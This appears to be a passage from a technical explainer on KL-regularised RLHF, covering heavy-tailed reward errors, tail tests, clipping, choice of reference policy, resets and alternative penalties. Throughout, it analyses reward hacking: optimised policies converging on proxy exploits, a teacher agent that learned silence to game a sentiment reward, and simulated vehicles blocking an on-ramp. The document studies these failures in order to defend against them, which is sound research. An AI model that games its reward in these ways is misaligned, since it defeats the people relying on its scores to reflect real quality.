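Theorem 4 describes the good case. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the tilted policy's expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The error must also be independent of the true reward, a condition that the paper gives elsewhere but omits from the theorem. With independence, the tilt acts on the true reward exactly as it would with a perfect proxy, as in the earlier forecast for normal errors. Z must also be finite for every λ, because with an exponential tail there is no optimum once β falls below a floor set by that tail.

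It is hard to replace independence with a weaker assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Almost all the highest proxy scores then belong to mediocre responses with large errors. The paper gives the limiting average true reward as 0. It should be 1, because responses with a true reward near 1 need the least error to reach a high score, but unlimited optimisation still brings only a limited gain.

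Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline even though open reward models appear light-tailed. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may simply have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

### Selecting high scores without a penalty

The tail of the error distribution matters just as much when a system keeps responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward. If the error is standard normal, a response with one extra point of true reward is about 15,000 times as likely to clear a threshold of 10. If the error instead exceeds t with probability 1/t², the extra point makes the response only 1.23 times as likely to clear that threshold, and only 1.002 times as likely to clear a threshold of 1,000. With this heavier tail, whether a response clears a high threshold depends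 almost entirely on the error rather than on the response's quality.

Theorems 5 and 6 generalise this under slightly stronger conditions on the tails. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the reference average when the error is heavy-tailed, and grows without limit when the error is light-tailed and the true reward is unbounded.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. The true reward had a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, so ordinary scores mainly reflected true reward. The true reward of the chosen response kept rising when errors were normal, but when they were heavy-tailed (lognormal or Student's t), it began to fall at an n of around 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations.

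Best-of-n limits how much the proxy reward is inflated, because it can make a response at most n times as likely as under the reference. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the chance of a proxy reward above t falls like exp(−t^θ), the average proxy reward grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). The simulation shows that limiting the proxy reward's inflation does not protect the true reward.

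### Tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on Llama's responses. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavier than exponential. The Llama result matters more in practice because nobody uses random tokens as a reference policy.

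Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.2377, against an average of about −0.33 for Llama's responses, and Llama gave it a log-probability of −1,339.70. For a policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time,

KL ≈ 0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats,

gain in proxy reward ≈ 0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257.

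Both lines in the paper have a minus sign where there should be a plus, but the totals are right. Keeping only the top-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama's responses would use the same KL and gain far more, so an optimiser would get very little from this sequence.

Sampled scores from newer reward models also look light-tailed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) examined Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model from 2025. A small language model completed each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times. Normal curves fitted to the top 20% of scores for each partial answer gave R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, and nine further partial answers showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

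Sampling is unnecessary for very short responses, because every possible response can be scored. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question. The extreme scores they list for one 2-billion-parameter model range only from about −9.6 to 4.6.

Since real proxies looked light-tailed, Zhang and colleagues made one heavy-tailed to test the effect on training. They raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Heavy tails may not be the only cause, because the change also removes most of the differences between ordinary responses. The eighth power, for example, turns a score of 2 into 256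 and a score of 0.5 into 0.004. They also trained a policy to exploit flaws in the Skywork model. The policy's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution despite the KL penalty, which is a reason to repeat any tail test on samples from the optimised policy.

Samples can also look well-behaved even when the reward model makes very large errors on other text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores on the same Skywork model of −3.42 for random tokens, 17.48 for answers by GPT-5 and up to 43.78 for gibberish found by optimisation without a KL penalty. The threat to a penalised policy depends on how likely the reference is to produce such gibberish. At β = 0.1, gibberish with a lead of 26.3 points outweighs answers of GPT-5's standard only if the reference gives all the gibberish together a probability above e⁻²⁶³.

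### Running the check

A practitioner can start by drawing several thousand responses from the reference for each of a few prompts and scoring them. Each prompt needs its own plot, because each has its own Z and pooling prompts with different spreads can make normal tails look heavy. An exponential quantile plot puts the i-th largest of n scores on the vertical axis and ln(n/i) on the horizontal. An exponential tail gives a straight line whose slope estimates s, the lower bound on β. The plot bends downwards if the tail is lighter than exponential and upwards if it is heavier.

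The Hill estimator measures how heavy the tail is by averaging ln(score/threshold) over all scores above a threshold. If P(r̂ > t) is proportional to 1/t^α, the estimate is about 1/α at every threshold, or 0.5 in the Pareto example. For lighter tails it falls slowly towards zero as the threshold rises, so the trend matters more than any single value. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 gives 0.18 for the top 1% of scores and 0.13 for the top 0.1%, while a power law with α = 5 gives 0.20 for both. With 30,000 samples, the top 0.1% is only 30 scores and the standard error is nearly a fifth of the estimate, so the estimator can barely distinguish 0.13 from 0.20. Kwa and colleagues' estimate for Starling on random tokens was about 0.20 at high scores and unstable at lower ones.

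The Hill estimator also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores, so adding 10 to every score shrinks the estimate without changing the policy. A sensible approach is to subtract the median score first, then check whether the conclusion holds with a different zero point.

Adversarial search covers part of what sampling misses. For every high-scoring response it finds, the practitioner should record the lead over the reference's average score and the log-probability under the reference. The response cannot take more than half of the tilted policy's probability unless β is below roughly

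lead / ln(1/π_ref(y)).

For the best Starling sequence, this ratio is 2.57/1,340, or about 0.002. Even a billion equally likely variants would reduce the denominator by only 21. But a failed search proves little, because any search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

Sample size limits the other tests in a similar way. If 30,000 samples contain no exploit, the exploits' total reference probability could be as high as one in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Exploits that common make up about half of the optimal policy's outputs if they outscore everything else by 9.2β, which is less than one point at β = 0.1. A clean quantile plot is therefore weaker evidence when β is lower.

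These tests all measure the proxy's scores, not its errors. A light-tailed proxy could in principle have heavy-tailed errors that the true reward cancels out, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. Ordinary, bounded errors are the more common danger. In the three-response example, the highest score is 5 and Z is finite at every λ, but the exploit still has 78% of the probability at β = 0.5.

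### Bounding and clipping the reward

One remedy for heavy tails is to change the penalty, for instance to chi-squared, and another is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing each score with the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats a reference response, averaged over several reference responses. All rewards then lie between 0 and 1, so Z is at most e^λ and an optimum exists at every β.

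In the three-response example, using the ordinary response as the comparison gives bounded rewards of 0.50 for the ordinary response, 0.88 for the good one and 0.99 for the exploit.

| β | P(good) | P(exploit) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.38 |
| 0.025 | 0.52 | 0.48 | −1.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.999 | −4.99 |

Bounding the scores by converting them to probabilities raises the peak true reward from about 0.5 to about 1.6. This happens because the conversion shrinks the exploit's lead over the good response from 3 points to 0.11 but leaves the good response 0.38 ahead of the ordinary one. The exploit still has the highest proxy reward, however, so the policy converges on it as β falls. The conversion also flattens real differences at the top of the scale, so responses with raw scores of 4 and 6 end up only 0.016 apart.

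The limit has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting only the average reward would fail under a heavy tail, because a few enormous scores can push the average to its limit at almost no KL. They also warn against limiting a reward whose true values are heavy-tailed. For example, if a trading agent's profits are clipped, its reward no longer reflects the size of its largest gains and losses.

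Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. With a ceiling of 2 in the three-response example, the good response and the exploit tie, so they keep their reference odds of 99 to 1 at every β. The expected true reward then rises towards 1.93 as the penalty weakens, instead of collapsing. A ceiling of 5 would change nothing, so a designer has to know the score above which the proxy becomes unreliable. Even with a well-placed ceiling, the result depends on how rarely the reference produces exploits that reach it.

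## Choosing the reference policy

If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the optimised policy does too, at any penalty strength. But language models rarely give a response zero probability, because they compute token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every string some probability unless a developer blocks certain tokens. In practice, a reference policy can only make a bad response rare, and a high enough proxy reward can make it common in the optimised policy.

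In the three-response example, the exploit scores 3 points more than the good response. It overtakes the good response once exp(3λ) exceeds the ratio of their reference probabilities, which happens at

λ = ln(p_good / p_exploit) / 3.

The table varies the exploit's reference probability and keeps the good response at 0.099.

| Exploit's reference probability | λ at which it overtakes | β at which it overtakes | Best expected true reward | β at that best value |
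|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.26 |
| One in a million | 3.8 | 0.26 | 1.78 | 0.42 |
| One in a billion | 6.1 | 0.16 | 1.98 | 0.26 |

From each row to the next, the exploit becomes a thousand times rarer, but the threshold rises by only 2.3 because it grows with the logarithm of rarity. Errors in the score affect the threshold more directly. Halving the exploit's 3-point lead would double the threshold, the same effect as making the exploit 99 times rarer.

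A rarer exploit also raises the best true reward that the same proxy can reach at any β, which adjusting β alone cannot do.

The rarity of an exploit under the reference policy has a drawback, though, when the reward model is trained on comparisons between responses sampled from that policy. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled has an 82% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, its score depends entirely on how the reward model generalises from other text.

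### Pretrained, fine-tuned or data-generating model

A pretrained model, trained only to predict text, is the broadest candidate. It gives some probability to almost every kind of writing, including good answers that no demonstrator thought of, but it also produces many poor answers. Supervised fine-tuning shifts probability towards answers like the demonstrations. Suppose it raises the probability of the good response in the example to about 0.5 and cuts that of the exploit to 0.0001. The reference then earns a true reward of about 1.0 before any optimisation, twice the highest true reward achievable from the original reference at any β. Optimisation can raise this to 1.80, at β ≈ 0.74.

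Choosing the model that wrote the responses in the comparison data has a different advantage, because the reward model was trained on similar text. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a work on the models behind many image generators, recommends collecting comparisons from models close to the intended policy, so that the learned reward is more reliable where it will be used. InstructGPT could use the supervised model and still largely have this advantage, because supervised policies had written most of the compared responses. The two choices differ when a developer reuses old comparisons with a new model or uses a public dataset of responses from other models.

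### When the comparisons and the reference do not match

Even with unlimited data, the fitted scores can depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. A single score per response cannot represent users with different preferences, so the fit favours the pairs that occur most often. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses how much this can harm users. It defines distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve within a KL limit, divided by the average utility a given method achieves.

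Its worst case for RLHF has three responses, A, B and C, illustrated here with example numbers. Almost all users value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The labeller noise κ is 0.1, and C is so common in the dataset that nearly every comparison involving A or B is against C. Both almost always lose, but B wins about 2.5 comparisons in 10,000 and A about 2.2, so B gets a slightly higher score even though A's average utility is 500 times B's.

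Now suppose the reference policy gives A and B about half the probability each and C almost none. A KL limit of ln 2 nats lets the policy move all its probability to A or to B, but not make C common. Maximising the fitted score moves the policy to B. Losses of this kind can provably grow exponentially with 1/κ (β in the paper), so the worst-case loss increases as labellers become more consistent.

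A moderate penalty would make the result less extreme. B's fitted lead over A is only 0.09 points, so at β = 0.5 the policy would still choose A about 45% of the time, if C is rare enough to ignore. The 500-fold loss occurs only if the policy uses its whole KL allowance to exploit a tiny difference in score.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) study RLHF with clipped rewards and trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference. In what they call a representative regime, this method's worst-case distortion is proportional to B/κ, apart from logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. B is 6.9 if the largest ratio is a thousand and 13.8 if it is a million. This slow growth fits their plain-language summary, in which they call the loss relatively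 moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. When the distributions match, distortion is of order 1/κ, which is optimal up to a constant.

These results are a reason to use the model that generated the comparison data as the reference, or to collect new comparisons from the reference the developer intends to use. But they only concern errors caused by disagreement among users, and a reward model makes other errors too. Matching the reference to the data also helps less as the policy moves away from the reference, because the comparisons no longer represent what the policy produces.

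### References that are too narrow or too weak

A reference policy suppresses rare good responses in the same way as rare exploits. A response with reference probability p needs a proxy-reward lead of about β ln(1/p) to take half of the tilted policy's probability. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that developers often create this problem. They train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), then use the small model as the starting point and reference for preference training. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviours and drop rare ones.

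Cha and Cho describe two traps. In the learning trap, the KL penalty on a desirable response grows without limit as its reference probability approaches zero. In the sampling trap, the policy never produces the response, so training has nothing to reinforce. The learning trap is fairly mild for the exact optimum. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 1.4 points is enough to recover a one-in-a-million response. The sampling trap is harder to escape, since training would need about a million samples to produce that response once.

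Experiments on mixtures of two-dimensional normal distributions tested whether to train a broad reference model on the reward before or after distilling it. The true distribution had eight clusters, the broad reference six, and the distilled reference four or three. The reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. The broad reference produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster reference. Over 20 random seeds, training on the reward before distilling gave higher rewards and less variable results than distilling first, and more training iterations did not close the gap.

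A test with small language models gave a similar result. One pipeline trained a 360-million-parameter model on the reward and then distilled it to 135 million parameters, while the other distilled first. Training before distillation gave higher reward under both PPO and a method that learns directly from preferences. However, the target was text to which the larger model already assigned high probability, so the test provides little evidence about recovering rare behaviour. Both tests also used rewards that were free of error. With an imperfect proxy, a narrow reference might exclude exploits as well as good responses, and these tests could not detect that benefit.

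A reference can also be broad enough but perform badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies four simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a fleet of autonomous vehicles has to keep highway traffic flowing, but the proxy rewards average speed, so the vehicles learn to block the on-ramp. The references were mediocre, and several imitated only a few demonstrations. Optimising the proxy with a penalty for diverging from the reference performed worse than the paper's own method, even when the penalty used the best-performing divergence.

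Their alternative pairs behaviour from the optimised policy with behaviour from the reference and uses preferences between them to learn a correction to the proxy. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, training favours lowering the worse behaviour's reward over raising the better one's. The resulting policies outperformed their references in all four tasks, and the method still matched or beat the other approaches when the reference was a randomly initialised policy. This evaluation somewhat favoured the repaired proxy, which received new preference labels, simulated from the true reward, while the penalised baseline received none. Still, comparisons with a poor reference can reveal errors in the proxy even when the optimised policy should not stay close to that reference.

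### A reference that imitates people

Developers often trust a reference policy because it imitates people who would not behave badly. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is not a reason to trust a policy that stays close to the imitator.

Training the imitator on trusted people's behaviour makes KL(people, imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy, imitator) small for the optimised policy. Neither limits KL(policy, people). Suppose the people never take some action, the imitator and the policy each take it with probability 0.001, and all three otherwise behave alike. Then KL(people, imitator) is 0.001 nats and KL(policy, imitator) is zero, but KL(policy, people) is infinite. If the policy took the action with probability one half, KL(policy, imitator) would still be only 2.8 nats.

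An ideal imitator has good reason to assign some probability to reward-maximising behaviour. Cohen and colleagues model it as a Bayesian reasoner that considers every computable account of how the demonstrators behave, with more prior weight on accounts that a shorter program can express. For any account that fits the data, there is an alternative that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Since the event has never occurred, both accounts fit all past observations equally well. If the alternative's program is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

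A policy can exploit this by behaving normally until the event and then following the rivals' prediction. Together the rivals hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief, so the policy's total KL is at most about Δ ln 2 nats. For Δ = 30 that is 21 nats, and at β = 0.1 a lead of 2.1 points in proxy reward would outweigh the penalty. By the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward with a bounded KL. The bound depends on how simple the reward function and the event are to describe, plus a term for a number that the policy's search needs. It does not depend on how the demonstrators behave or how long the policy acts.

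More training data helps very little. It helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

To look for a similar effect in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was a score from 0 to 1, assigned by a separate model, for how positive each reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because it either prevented learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy. They therefore built the agent so that its total KL over a conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

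With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each of its empty replies received a reward of 0.5 for neutral sentiment. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its KL budget in the first few exchanges, because Mixtral itself predicted more empty replies once the transcript contained several. The agents with 10 nats partly adopted the same strategy. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts from the agents and the untrained model.

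| Comparison | Share in which the first was judged better | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | ±4.1 |
| Untrained model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | ±3.6 |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | ±4.3 |

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to selecting one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total KL, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. A low average KL per token can therefore accompany a complete change in behaviour, and they advise developers to track the total KL.

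The experiment supports the claim that simple, unusual behaviour needs little KL divergence. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and nobody measured how often real teachers fall silent. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons other than its optimality, so one step of their argument remains untested.

The theorem proves that a high-reward policy exists near the imitator, but not that training will find it. Its bound also includes the length of a program that computes the reward. That program is short if the agent observes its rewards and only has to add them up, but a learned reward model with billions of parameters may have no short description, in which case the bound permits a very large KL. Even then, a particular exploit can be simple, such as silence, which can be described without knowing the sentiment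 model's parameters.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0, while another gives 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. Averaging the two equally would give the third action a probability of 0.01. The cautious imitator instead assigns 0.80, 0.10 and 0, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.10.

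If the true account is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least its KL from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second. Requests for help become rare, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where errors could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might omit the account that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far a system can surpass it.

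### Resetting the reference during training

Some developers replace the reference with the current policy at intervals. If each run reaches its ideal policy, the effect is easy to calculate. The first run multiplies the original reference by exp(λ r̂), and the next run multiplies the result by the same factor again. After k runs the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(kλ r̂(y)),

which is the ideal policy of a single run at β/k. The next table shows four runs at β = 2 in the three-response example.

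| Runs completed | Equivalent β | P(exploit) | Expected true reward | KL from latest reference | KL from original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.385 | −1.08 | 0.42 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.777 | −3.51 | 0.34 | 5.19 |

A developer who monitors only the divergence from the latest reference never sees it exceed 0.42 nats, even as the policy comes to choose the exploit 78% of the time.

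On this calculation, resets have no advantage over a lower β, but Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found one in actual training (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries in the dataset.

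| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also tried a range of weaker penalties with a fixed reference, but none matched the resets. The equivalence with β/k assumes that every run reaches its exact optimum, so the difference probably comes from how training searches for that optimum.

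Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training makes to the model's parameters. After each reset, the gradient first grew and the proxy reward rose quickly. The reward then levelled off and the gradient shrank. As the gradient shrank, small random changes to the parameters lowered the reward less, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The researchers therefore kept training after the reward levelled off, and only then reset again.

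Their theory connects these observations by assuming that similar responses have similar true rewards. If the proxy score jumps sharply between similar responses, it must be wrong for at least one of them. Training that settles where the proxy reward is flat avoids these spikes, but it doesn't help when the proxy overrates a whole broad region. The proof applies to continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not to text.

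If the explanation is right, developers could penalise the size of the gradient directly and drop the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tried this on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. For Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the gradient penalty had win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a KL penalty. Resets beat the fixed KL penalty only for the smallest model, so their advantage in summarisation may not generalise.

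The benefit was clearer when a language model graded answers to school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 37.5% of problems correctly before training. After training, it answered 1.9% correctly with no penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with a gradient penalty. These results are a strong reason to test gradient penalties, but they come from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

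### Penalising against several references

Instead of replacing the original reference, a developer can penalise divergence from several references at once. Give reference i a weight α_i, with weights that sum to 1, and maximise

E[r̂] − β · Σ α_i KL(π, π_i).

Writing out the penalty as an average over the policy's responses gives

Σ α_i KL(π, π_i) = E_π[ln π(y) − Σ α_i ln π_i(y)].

The weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the π_i(y)^α_i. Dividing that product by its total over all responses, C, turns it into a distribution, π_mix, and the penalty becomes KL(π, π_mix) − ln C. Since C does not depend on the policy, the problem is the same as one with the single reference π_mix, and the solution is proportional to

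π_1(y)^α_1 · π_2(y)^α_2 · … · exp(λ r̂(y)).

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this result, which replaces an earlier approximation based on a weighted harmonic mean. The paper presents multiple references as a way to gain diversity, but the geometric mean has almost the opposite effect. If one model gives a response a probability of 0.1 and another gives it one in 100,000, their equally weighted geometric mean is 0.001 before rescaling, whereas a plain average would be about 0.05. If any reference gives a response zero probability, the combined probability is also zero.

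This makes the combination more useful for caution than for breadth. If a second reference gave the three-response exploit a probability of one in a million and agreed with the first about the good response, the exploit would overtake the good response at λ = 2.7, midway between the thresholds of 1.5 and 3.8. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator is stricter because it uses the lowest probability instead of an average.

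In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to the initial model, with weight α, and the current policy, with weight 1 − α. Standard PPO separately restricts how far the new policy moves from each, and they argue that the combined restriction becomes too tight as the current policy moves away from the initial model. In a test on helpful responses, a judge model preferred their version's responses to standard PPO's in 58.5% of comparisons, or 60.4% when they also kept PPO's usual limit on each update. Their versions also achieved higher proxy reward for a given KL.

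The two-anchor method also changes the effective penalty. If the current policy is the initial model tilted at strength s, the next ideal policy is tilted at strength (1 − α)s + λ. With a fixed proxy, repeated updates bring the strength to λ/α, which gives the ordinary tilted policy for a penalty coefficient of αβ. At α = 0.5 and β = 1, that coefficient is 0.5. The method makes rare responses easier to reach, but for any α above zero it cannot produce a response that has zero probability under the initial model, although He and colleagues describe it as reaching responses outside that model's support.

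A developer who wants the breadth of several models can average their probabilities and use the result as one reference. With two equally weighted models, every response keeps at least half the probability that either model gives it, so its handicap is at most β ln 2 (about 0.69β) greater than with the model that gives it the higher probability. This also applies to exploits, so each exploit's handicap is nearly as low under the average as under the model that makes it more likely.

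## Choosing what to penalise

KL(π, π_ref) is one way to measure how far a policy has moved from its reference, and penalising a different measure gives a different policy for the same proxy and reference. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which the policy changes the probability of response y. Many measures, known as f-divergences, have the form E_ref[f(w)], where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0.

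### Four penalties and their optimal policies

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the penalised objective. The marginal value of probability, r̂(y) − β f′(w(y)), must therefore equal the same number τ for every response the policy uses:

f′(w(y)) = (r̂(y) − τ) / β.

The value of τ is set so that the probabilities sum to 1. The formula gives the optimal policy for each choice of f, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) builds on it.

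- KL(π, π_ref) uses f(w) = w ln w. Then ln w + 1 = (r̂ − τ)/β, so w is proportional to exp(r̂/β), which is the tilted policy.
- KL(π_ref, π), which averages over the reference's samples, uses f(w) = −ln w. Then −1/w = (r̂ − τ)/β, so π = β π_ref/(τ − r̂), with τ above the highest score.
- Chi-squared divergence uses f(w) = ½(w − 1)². Then w = 1 + (r̂ − τ)/β, and w is zero wherever this expression would be negative. Some papers leave out the ½, which doubles the divergence.

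A hard limit on w gives a fourth policy, the quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks the reference's responses by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. No policy with w ≤ 1/q has a higher expected proxy reward, because the quantiliser gives the highest-scoring responses as much probability as the limit allows.

The table shows all four methods on the three-response example, in which the ordinary response has reference probability 0.90, the good one 0.099 and the exploit 0.001. The middle columns use the setting that gives each method its highest true reward. In the last column, every method has the same proxy reward, 2.07.

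| Penalty | w = π/π_ref | Best setting | P(good) | P(exploit) | Best true reward | True reward at proxy reward 2.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π_ref, π) | β/(τ − r̂) | β ≈ 5.8 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.25 | −1.69 |
| KL(π, π_ref) | exp(r̂/β)/Z | β ≈ 1.26 | 0.34 | 0.037 | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Chi-squared | 1 + (r̂ − τ)/β, or 0 | β ≈ 0.20 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Quantiliser | 1/q in the top fraction, else 0 | q = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.93 | 1.83 |

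The differences come from how much each penalty rises when a policy makes a very rare response common. Suppose a policy moves 5% of the probability of every other response to one with a reference probability of one in a billion. KL(π_ref, π) rises by only 0.05 nats, however rare the response was, because the reference policy almost never samples it. KL(π, π_ref) rises by 0.84 nats, and the chi-squared divergence by 1.25 million. Penalising KL(π_ref, π) therefore discourages a policy from dropping responses that the reference policy gives, but hardly discourages it from adding an exploit.

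At a proxy reward of 2.07, the tilted policy has a KL of 1.6 nats and the chi-squared policy has a KL of 2.3 nats. The tilted policy reaches the same reward with a lower KL by choosing the exploit 23% of the time.

A badly chosen β also does less harm with the chi-squared penalty here. The true reward stays above the reference's until β falls to about 0.012, one seventeenth of its best value. With the usual KL penalty, reducing β by about a third from its best value makes the policy worse than the reference. Still, all of these policies converge on the exploit if their limits are loosened enough.

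Chi-squared's strictness also makes rare good responses harder to reach. A response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference needs a lead in proxy reward of about 14β to receive half the probability under the KL penalty, and about 500,000β under chi-squared. With scores between 0 and 5 and β = 0.5, the chi-squared policy can make a response at most 11 times as likely as it is under the reference, while the KL-penalised policy could in principle make one 22,000 times as likely. Chi-squared therefore suits dependable improvement among fairly common responses, but works badly for finding responses the reference almost never produces.

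The quantiliser's guarantee holds for any proxy. If each response's harm is a non-negative number, the policy's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference's. Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q. But this doesn't ensure any improvement, and the bound is low only if the reference does little harm. The quantiliser also ignores the size of score differences, so within the top fraction it doesn't favour an excellent response over a barely adequate one.

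### Why chi-squared matches squared error

A designer can estimate the proxy's mean squared error by labelling samples from the reference, and chi-squared divergence converts that figure into a limit on the error under the optimised policy. Let e be the proxy's error minus its reference average, and write χ² for E_ref[(w − 1)²], without the ½. The policy's average error is then

E_π[e] = E_ref[(w − 1) · e] ≤ √χ² · √(E_ref[e²]).

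The equality holds because e averages zero under the reference, and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ proxy gain − √χ² · (root mean squared error under the reference).

In the example, the root mean squared error is 0.32. The best chi-squared policy has √χ² = 3.04, so errors can account for at most 0.96 of its 1.87-point proxy gain. That guarantees a true gain of at least 0.91, and the actual gain is 1.63. For the tilted policy with the same proxy reward, √χ² is 7.4, so errors could account for more than the whole proxy gain. No true gain is guaranteed, and the policy's true reward falls.

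The corresponding bound for KL is the entropy inequality, which replaces the mean squared error with an average of exp(te) for some positive t. Rare large errors can dominate this average. For the same chi-squared policy, the bound gives no guarantee because it allows errors to inflate the score by up to 4.3 points.

The chi-squared guarantee still requires the correct mean squared error. If the labelled sample misses the exploit, as a sample of 500 probably would, the designer will estimate the error as zero and conclude that the whole proxy gain is real.

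Chi-squared has another convenient property. As long as no response's probability reaches zero, w − 1 is the score minus its reference average, divided by β. The expected value of any quantity g then shifts by exactly

E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, r̂) / β.

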